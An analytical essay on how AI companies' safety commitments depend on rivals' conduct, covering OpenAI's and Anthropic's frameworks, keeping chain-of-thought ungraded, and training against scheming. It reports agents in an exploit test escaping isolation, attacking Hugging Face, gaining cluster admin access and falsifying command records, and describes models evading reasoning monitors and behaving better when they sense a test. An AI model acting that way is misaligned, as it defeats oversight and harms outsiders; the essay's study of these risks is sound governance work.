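The conditions that protect OpenAI and the public from a bad response also protect the rival. If Aster retaliated within them, the third condition would spare Birch most of the danger from riskier agents at Aster, and the fourth might leave Birch with part of its lead. Even if the clause allowed Aster to win back all its lost ground while keeping its agents as safe as before, it would deter Birch only if Birch was barely tempted to cheat. At s = 2, Birch would get 5 in every later round, which is more than the 3 it gets by keeping its promise, so the threat would not deter it however patient it was. At s = 6, Birch would get 5 instead of the 7 it gets by keeping its promise, and a weight of one third on the next round would be enough to deter it.

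To use the clause, OpenAI would have to tell the public that it was lowering its safeguards because another company's were worse, and give evidence for the comparison. This condition might punish the rival in a different way, because customers and regulators could turn against it, and the announcement itself would not make OpenAI's models riskier. But customers and regulators might also turn against OpenAI for becoming less careful.

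Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's standards less visibly. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the public evidence about those companies' safeguards. The four conditions do not apply to this judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might see that a rival's carelessness had influenced a decision, but they could not easily tell how much.

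### OpenAI's safeguards since April 2025

OpenAI does not appear to have used the adjustment clause. In the largest known changes to its safeguards since then, it tightened them in response to its own models.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated its abilities. The company paused some training and made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost.

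OpenAI accepted this substantial safety tax without asking any rival to do the same. The reduction in its own risk was apparently enough to justify it, though OpenAI recognized this only after a break-in. A developer that learns the value of caution only from accidents is poorly prepared for a danger as well hidden as scheming.

The adjustment clause seems to remain in force, but a rival can't rely on the next version of OpenAI's framework including it. OpenAI had expected to update its April 2025 framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold and still referred readers to the April 2025 framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. OpenAI does not seem to have published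 a replacement by early December.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

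Anthropic's promise allowed exceptions from the beginning. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, quote the exceptions in the first two versions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

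Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer had suggested escape clauses, led the work. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The second reason was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that some safeguards it had planned might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level of protection against model theft was "currently not possible".

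In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version of its rewritten policy, Anthropic also argues more generally that the total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

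This argument changes what the two-developer model implies about a cautious company. So far, the competitive loss, L, has included only customers and money. If Aster thinks that falling behind Birch would also make the world more dangerous, it will add that danger to L, and its fear of AI becomes a reason to keep up. At s = 8, Aster would not retaliate, because it would lose 1. If the added danger raises L by 2, Aster would gain 1 by retaliating. A company that cares a great deal about safety may therefore make a more credible threat than its fear of scheming suggests.

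But the argument is weaker for anti-scheming practices than for a pause. A careful developer's presence at the frontier is valuable because its models are safer and it can study them honestly. If it stays there by training models that may be scheming, it loses much of that value, and its safety research may depend on help from models it can't trust. The argument also favours what a company in a race would want to do anyway, which is a reason to ask for better evidence than the company's own opinion of its influence.

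### What Version 3.0 changed

Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describe the main change as a reversal of Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now promises a weaker set and will add the stronger ones, which it calls "industry-wide recommendations", if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had, and it still promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

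Anthropic also dropped a duty that bears directly on scheming. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model did not cross this threshold but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the duty. It had by then begun to publish reports on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and the new policy requires a broader Risk Report every three to six months, which may cover much of the same material.

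Under its new policy, Anthropic may justify going ahead by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems unavoidably create. If it relies partly on this argument when the risk across the industry is high, it must use its Risk Report to compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the company's directors.

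OpenAI's clause requires it to stay somewhat more protective than the rival, so its minimum safeguards depend on the rival's. Anthropic's minimum is fixed. It has promised to keep certain safeguards regardless, but it has no duty to remain more careful than the rival. Anthropic's minimum would be stricter than OpenAI's if the rival had almost no safeguards, but OpenAI's might be stricter if the rival had fairly good ones.

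### Three commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy sets out what the company will do in three situations.

| What Anthropic would have to know | What it promises in that case |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
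| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

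Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead depends on how far along competitors are, not on how they behave. The promise resembles the restraint of the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case. A competitor can end Anthropic's obligation by catching up, and a careless competitor may catch up sooner.

The promise to match careful competitors is close to the conditional commitment between Aster and Birch, and is a form of upward matching. Its weakness is that it binds Anthropic only if "all" of those competitors can show that they are careful. Suppose five competitors are near the frontier, and each independently has a 90% chance of being able to show this. The chance that all five can is only 59%. One careless company would release Anthropic from the promise, even if the other four had done everything Anthropic recommends. A promise to match the average competitor, or the best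 one, would not have this problem, but it would leave Anthropic exposed to the careless one.

The promise to copy a better safeguard is the easiest of the three to keep, because it applies only when the safeguard would burden Anthropic no more than it burdens the competitor. A safeguard that slows both companies could still qualify.

The first two promises apply only to highly capable models, so changing the definition of "highly capable" changes what they cover. Anthropic has adjusted that definition twice since February. A model now counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is running at double its normal pace, probably in part because of automated research. In July 2026, Version 3.4 clarified that overall progress has to speed up, so the threshold would not apply if AI tools only kept progress steady while other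 sources of progress declined.

The first two promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating what follows from meeting the threshold, and it has not said publicly whether it considers itself clearly ahead or its competitors careful enough.

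Outsiders would struggle to check whether the promises are in force. The evaluator METR, which had access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, calculated that its figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal pace, against a threshold of 2. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers concerned still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Since Anthropic itself finds the question this close, a rival cannot know the answer.

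Version 3.4 still appeared to be the current policy in mid-November. The other revisions since February did not change the three situations, but one in April clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause at any time. Anthropic did so on 30 November, when it delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

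### A threat, a release or an assurance?

None of these clauses is a threat in the sense that matters for Aster and Birch. OpenAI promises only that it *may* respond, and only in ways that do little harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the clause, lists it under "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape" and does not mention discouraging anyone. OpenAI can also invoke the clause in response to companies that never promised anything. It is a release clause, as were the two that Anthropic had before 2026.

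Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is an assurance that it will keep its safeguards if they keep theirs. Anthropic leaves open what it will do if they don't. Appendix A has no row for a careless competitor that is level with Anthropic, which is the situation Birch created. In that situation, Anthropic keeps its fixed floor, may use the argument about marginal risk for the rest, and would "strongly consider" pausing. Birch could conclude that Anthropic might do almost anything above the floor, but it would also have a published list of the safeguards that Anthropic will keep however badly Birch behaves. That list undermines the deterrence Aster needs, though it is the most reassuring part of the policy for everyone who uses the models.

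A release clause can still deter a rival even if it wasn't written to, because the rival may expect the company to use it to catch up. But this works only if the release is large enough to take away the rival's advantage, and OpenAI and Anthropic have written their clauses to keep the release small or make it awkward to use.

Other developers have similar provisions. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It attached none of OpenAI's conditions. Meta took a less direct approach in its *Frontier AI Framework*, published the same month, by basing its thresholds on whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's would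 no longer be unique, and the stricter requirements might never apply, without Meta having to lower them or announce a change.

### Could the clauses start a downward spiral?

The obvious objection to a release clause is that each company's relaxation could justify the next one's. OpenAI's fourth condition, that its safeguards stay more protective than the other company's, is a good answer if everyone can measure safeguards accurately. If two companies both follow this rule, only the more careful one can lower its standards, and it has to stop before it reaches the other's level, so they can't keep lowering their standards in turn.

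Both companies could lower their safeguards if each underrated the other's. Suppose both deserve 8 out of 10, but each rates the other two points too low. Each believes its rival is at 6, so it can drop to 7 and still consider itself more careful. Each then sees the other at 5 and can drop to 6. Every step is small enough to pass as no meaningful increase in risk. Having to confirm the facts rigorously and publish evidence should catch some of these mistakes, but a company knows its own safeguards far better than its rival's. The error could easily be larger than two points for practices against scheming, because their effect is so hard to measure.

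Williams and Freund worry about a different kind of spiral, in which companies copy each other's policies. Many companies had modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. If Anthropic now considers its earlier promises unrealistic, others may weaken theirs too, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. OpenAI's tightening in August is some evidence against this, but an accident caused it, so it is weak evidence of what companies that haven't had one will do.

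They also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let its promise to pause seem more binding than it was. Such a loss of trust matters more for an assurance than for almost any other promise, because a careful competitor that relies on Anthropic to match its caution has to believe that Anthropic will still be bound when doing so becomes difficult. Anthropic has already rewritten one promise before keeping it became difficult.

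Anthropic replies that the alternatives were worse. It could have kept the old promise and defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, began with a rather negative view of the change but came to agree with much of Anthropic's reasoning. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and then used the release clause, or replaced it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because a company that needs its release clause has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot. The loss of the promise to pause troubles them less than it does others, because they had doubted that Anthropic would keep it.

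This is a fair defence of honesty, but the incentive they describe remains after the rewrite. Anthropic can still go ahead by arguing that it adds little to the total risk, and the people who prepare that argument work for the company that wants to go ahead. Approval by the board and the Trust is a check, but a weaker one than the public embarrassment of breaking a promise. Williams and Freund similarly complain that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They also think a company that blames a collective-action problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

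A simpler defect, which would be easy to repair, is that Anthropic does not have to announce policy changes in advance. Its board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company needs to publish the new version only by the day it takes effect. A competitor that had adopted a burdensome practice because Anthropic promised to match it might therefore not learn that the promise had ended until that day. The United States, by contrast, had to give six months' notice before it left the INF Treaty. Even three months' notice would make Anthropic's assurance worth more, because the competitor would have time to respond before it was left following the practice alone.

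### Safeguards without a prescribed method of training

Neither company promises to train its models in any particular way. OpenAI lists several arguments that could show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. One is that the model applies human values consistently and shows few signs of deception or scheming, and another is that humans and other AI systems oversee it effectively. Anthropic recommends that developers argue that their models won't carry out sabotage, but it does not specify what form the argument should take. Either company could therefore stop using a method such as MONA without invoking any clause about competitors, as long as it could make its case another way.

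A rival might learn of the change from Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic promises either to keep the safeguards it describes in them or to report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. Reports come at least every six months, so such a disclosure would fall within the four quarters Aster has to discover a breach at s = 2. But to protect trade secrets, Anthropic may remove from the public version details of its training methods, which a rival would need.

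## A practice in use: not rewarding models for how their written reasoning looks

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly describe a training practice that neither company's safety policy requires. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Both companies say they try not to reward or penalise a model for what it writes there, so that the steps stay informative. This does more to help people notice scheming than to make it less likely, so it is an anti-scheming practice only in a loose sense. But developers have followed it long enough to show how much of the benefit goes to the developers themselves.

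### What the practice costs

When developers train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, a grader, often another AI model, scores the result of each attempt. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning led to a high score. Under this practice, the grader does not see the reasoning, because a model that loses marks for admitting in its reasoning that it is cheating may learn to keep cheating without admitting it.

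Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model's written reasoning can be worth reading. On hard tasks, a standard model has to use its written steps as working memory, because it can do only a limited amount of thinking between one word and the next. On easier tasks, it often writes its thoughts down anyway, though training could remove this tendency. An automated monitor can read the steps and flag suspicious ones, but it will miss any harmful reasoning the model does without writing it down.

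About forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed that paper in July 2025. They asked developers to measure how informative their models' reasoning is, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. The researchers spoke only for themselves, so the paper binds no company. They also warned that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning in its present form might rule out better safety methods. For example, a developer might reasonably accept slightly less informative reasoning if grading it made the model behave much better. A company that started grading reasoning could therefore cite the paper in its defence.

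Keeping the grader from seeing the reasoning takes little work. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, guesses in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a process that catches most mistakes would take a couple of person-weeks. The developer also gives up some improvements, since it cannot directly train the reasoning to be shorter, tidier or more careful. It may also have to hide the reasoning from customers, because their complaints about embarrassing passages would create pressure to clean them up. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says this was the main reason the company hid the reasoning of its first such model. Hiding it also made the model harder for rivals to copy.

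Reading the reasoning costs much more than leaving it ungraded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company monitors all use of the model with tools, both in its products and internally, at "significant compute cost". A developer could skip this monitoring and still follow the practice, but it would learn little from the reasoning it left ungraded.

### Who gets the benefit

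The developer gets some of the benefit almost immediately. In one experiment, OpenAI gave an agent partly written software and told it to make all the tests pass, while a monitor read its reasoning, actions and final outputs. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the agent discovered two cheats that worked in nearly all the training environments, so a developer that missed them would have paid for a lot of training that taught the agent to cheat.

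A developer would want to know this even if it thought scheming was not a real risk. In the two-developer model, Birch at s = 2 would keep any practice whose cost and competitive loss totaled less than 2, whatever Aster did, and hiding the reasoning from the grader may well meet that condition.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions. Pachocki calls it OpenAI's primary bet for checking how models behave outside the situations they trained on. He also expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If he is right, a developer that can read its models' reasoning may be able to move faster than one that cannot, and part of the safety tax becomes a commercial advantage.

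Anthropic expects less from the practice. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote that it had "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture. It relied on the weaker claim that if a model leaves a fact out of its written reasoning, it has to think about that fact without the help of writing, which limits how sophisticated its plans can be. So two companies that both worry about scheming can assign quite different values to s for the same practice, because they disagree about how well it works.

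Outsiders benefit when a developer catches a dangerous model before it reaches anyone else's systems. They can also learn from a model's reasoning after an incident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the Hugging Face break-in. Rivals benefit too, because a fault in one company's model is a warning to others that train similar ones.

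Nobody has measured how the benefit divides between the developer and everyone else, but it clearly depends on the kind of failure. If an agent fakes its test results, the developer and its customers bear nearly all the loss. If an agent sabotages its developer's research, the developer suffers first and others may suffer later. If an agent breaks into other companies' computers, or does something worse, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. The developer therefore gets most of the benefit when failures are common and minor, and the smallest share when they are rare and terrible. As long as the same readable reasoning helps with both, a company that protects it for commercial reasons also protects everyone else.

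### Training directly against scheming

A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, gives a different view of what a developer gains. The researchers taught two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to a task, and trained them to reason about these rules before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments unlike those in the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

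Most of this gain, if it is real, goes to the developer and its customers, because an agent that does not lie about its work is a better product. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only when a model thinks someone is checking, and the researchers could not say how much. A few serious failures also remained. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen of Apollo and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, confirms that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

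A developer that adopts such training spends resources on it without knowing how much it improves safety. The researchers could see the problem only because they could read the reasoning, so leaving reasoning ungraded also helps a developer judge its other safety practices. The two practices conflict to some extent, because teaching a model to reason about rules changes what it writes. A developer that pushes this training too hard may get reasoning that recites the rules and reveals less.

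### Who has slipped, and how rivals reacted

Pachocki writes that OpenAI has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". Anthropic's April risk report states a similar rule and discloses two exceptions. Filters with access to the reasoning selected some of the example transcripts used in training. More seriously, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected office tasks, tasks that involve operating a graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

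Redwood Research counts two other lapses at Anthropic. While training Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid grading the reasoning. In Opus 4.6, a separate error exposed fewer than 0.01% of the samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood thinks a few person-hours of checking would have revealed the larger error when it first happened. In what it calls wild speculation, it suggests that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of all of them. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its case for safety, so protecting it was not a top priority.

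That explanation supports the idea that a developer's own benefit determines how careful it is, but it also shows the weakness of relying on that benefit. Anthropic takes scheming seriously, and the precaution took little effort. Yet the company repeatedly failed to follow the practice, which helped its own safety case only modestly, though outsiders might have valued it more.

Redwood Research praised OpenAI at the time for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later disclosed the same kind of mistake, which it had found by building a system to search its past training for graded reasoning. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the faulty grader had scored about 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of how informative the reasoning was had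 stayed fairly constant. Redwood, which had seen a draft and asked for changes, thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. It still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the model had learned to keep quiet about something alarming, such as a wish for power. If the model had rarely mentioned such things to begin with, OpenAI's general measure would not show that it had stopped. Redwood could not settle the question, partly because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons.

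There is no record of any developer starting to grade reasoning because Anthropic or OpenAI had done so. Instead, after Anthropic published some of its mistakes, OpenAI looked for its own and published them. This is weak evidence about what rivals would do after a deliberate breach. Anthropic and OpenAI had graded reasoning by accident and wanted to fix the problem, they had made no agreement with each other, and grading reasoning would have won a rival few customers. A company that quietly copied them would also have had no reason to announce it.

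We can learn more from the lapses about how a conditional commitment would work. Anthropic had full access to its own code, yet it overlooked the larger error while training three models. An outside evaluator looking for exactly this error might have caught it, but a rival would have had almost no chance. If any breach by Birch had ended Aster's promise, a bug at Birch would have released Aster. An agreement about this practice would need to distinguish a mistake that a developer reports and corrects from a decision to continue the breach.

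Retaliating in kind would be an odd response in either case. Aster would let its graders see the reasoning, gain very little advantage over Birch, and lose some of its ability to tell what its own agents were doing. Resuming the practice might not restore that ability. Redwood points out that OpenAI trains some models partly on the outputs of earlier ones, so a later model may inherit uninformative reasoning from its predecessor. The harm could therefore extend to several generations of models even if Aster meant to abandon the practice for only one.

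### A much more tempting shortcut

A developer can also lose the ability to read a model's reasoning by changing the model's design. Part of OpenAI's Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same section of the network several times without producing text in between. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

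OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn consulted were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard because "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. The critics expected rivals to copy the method for the savings, whether or not they wanted to punish anyone.

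The enforcement needed to keep reasoning readable therefore depends on how much a developer gives up by doing so. A developer has little to gain by showing the reasoning to its graders, so self-interest may be enough to stop it. But a design that made reasoning less readable and halved the computing bill could give a rival a real lead, and many developers would be tempted both to adopt it first and to follow a rival that did. A threat to follow would be credible in this case, but carrying it out would bring about the outcome that the critics fear.

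Astra also shows that following the rule does not guarantee reasoning that developers can reliably monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra includes incriminating information in its reasoning less often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Pachocki thinks this is because models now mix their reasoning with messages that developers have to grade, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything. He does not blame the new design. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", partly because of the limits of monitoring.

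This makes it hard to decide what developers should promise each other. If they promise only to keep graders away from the reasoning, all of them could comply while the reasoning became useless. If they promise a certain level of readability, a developer could break its word by training a more capable model, and its rivals could not easily tell this from cheating. A commenter on *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that a developer who promised a result would also learn whether it had complied only after paying to train the model, when the people arguing against release would be in a weak position. ("Neuralese" is reasoning in a model's internal signals instead of words.) The commenter prefers a ban on model designs that use neuralese, which a company can apply before paying for training.

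TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that researchers on both sides of the dispute helped write the 2025 position paper. They agreed that developers should measure and report how readable the reasoning was, but the paper did not say how much readability was enough. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence of how their designs and training methods affect readability. This evidence could reassure a careful rival that others were being careful too, though a company might have to reveal something about its design to provide it.

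### Why a developer's own interest may fall short

OpenAI has tried to follow this practice since its first reasoning models, and Anthropic has more recently stated a similar rule, even though there is no agreement under which either could be punished for dropping it. But three things limit how far the same motive can sustain other practices.

A cheaper design lowers a developer's next computing bill, while the main benefit of readable reasoning may come years later, when a model has a plan to hide. That benefit can shrink in the meantime. Suppose a developer in the two-developer model values readable reasoning at 8, against a combined cost and competitive loss of 7. If its models' reasoning becomes less informative and the value falls to 6, the developer will want to drop the practice, even though no rival has done anything wrong. Pachocki's account of Astra suggests that the value is already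 falling. OpenAI has so far responded by looking for ways to restore it, so the company does not appear to be giving up on the practice.

Developers also disagree about the danger. A developer that expects its models to be harmless will still want to catch faked test results, but it can often do that by checking the results directly. It would see little reason to pay extra for a design that keeps the reasoning readable, or to refuse savings that its rivals accept. The everyday benefit that makes the cheap version of the practice popular would therefore not persuade it to follow the expensive version.

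The last limit would remain even if every developer agreed about the danger and looked far ahead. Suppose a disaster would destroy a company worth $1 trillion and do $9 trillion of harm to everyone else. A practice that lowers the chance of this disaster by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to the company and $90 billion to everyone else. If the practice costs the company $20 billion, the company will drop it, even though its total benefit is five times its cost. A rival's threat to drop the practice too would not give the company any of that $90 billion, and carrying out the threat would add to the danger.

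Broader evidence also counts against relying on companies' self-interest for safety. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, found in July that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. Anthropic ranked highest, with a C+. The institute graded the companies' safety efforts as a whole, so its findings are weak evidence about any single training practice, and a company may weaken a promise and still do what it had promised. Still, the companies weakened these commitments even though they had the same private reasons to be careful as when they made them.

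## The commitments of 2026 and punishment by outsiders

In the second half of 2026, AI companies made several new safety promises, some individually and some jointly. A company that broke one would have risked little beyond embarrassment. Governments, evaluators, employees and customers could also punish a developer without training a riskier model.

### A request and a break-in

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement contained no company commitments, so a signatory's employer could have sped up development without violating it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms themselves.

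The same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found that a shared service for installing software let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, where they pooled ideas for cheating.

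METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. These agents already knew how to produce the flags but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents also learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

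This was probably not scheming, because the agents were trying to pass a test and METR did not report that they were hiding a longer-term goal. An anti-scheming practice might still help with this kind of failure, which hurt the developer as well as outsiders. By 19 July, agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

### What the failure cost OpenAI, and how rivals responded

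OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and alignment, and quarantined the model mainly responsible. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

State governments also acted. Alabama issued a subpoena, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand for answers by 15 states. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had too much safety work to go public that year.

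The incident does not seem to have deterred investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that by the end of September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A valuation reflects much more than one incident, but most of the visible harm to OpenAI was a delay it imposed on itself.

OpenAI might have avoided that delay with precautions it already had. It was monitoring the reasoning of many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not realise what was happening. According to KQED, Hugging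 Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests. The gaps in OpenAI's monitoring resemble Anthropic's repeated failure to keep reasoning away from its graders, in that both companies had good reason to take a precaution but did not apply it consistently.

Rivals responded publicly by tightening their safeguards, though the evidence for this comes mostly from Anthropic. In his September essay, Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and wrote that every leading developer should act as if it had happened to them. Anthropic then changed some of its practices. The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the essay, which is a much smaller step. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models entered other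 organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident. No rival is known to have cited OpenAI's failure as a reason to lower its own safeguards.

The OpenAI incident is limited evidence about Aster and Birch. Birch gained a lead by dropping its practice, which put Aster under pressure to follow, whereas OpenAI's carelessness slowed it down, and a rival that copied it would have risked the same delay. OpenAI also had not broken any agreement with its competitors. Still, the incident suggests that a visible accident makes other developers more worried about their own models, which raises their own-risk benefit. A breach that led to a better product and no accident would not have this effect.

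### What the companies promised from September to November

Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. The first was to embed outside evaluators in the company, and it was the only step Anthropic promised without conditions. The evaluators would check Anthropic's commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) says they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, required cooperation from other companies and probably the government. The third required cooperation from other countries, including China.

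The evaluators would know immediately if Anthropic withdrew their access. But if Anthropic never took the second step, it could say that the others had not agreed. A company that makes its promise depend on rivals therefore protects itself from blame as well as from being left behind.

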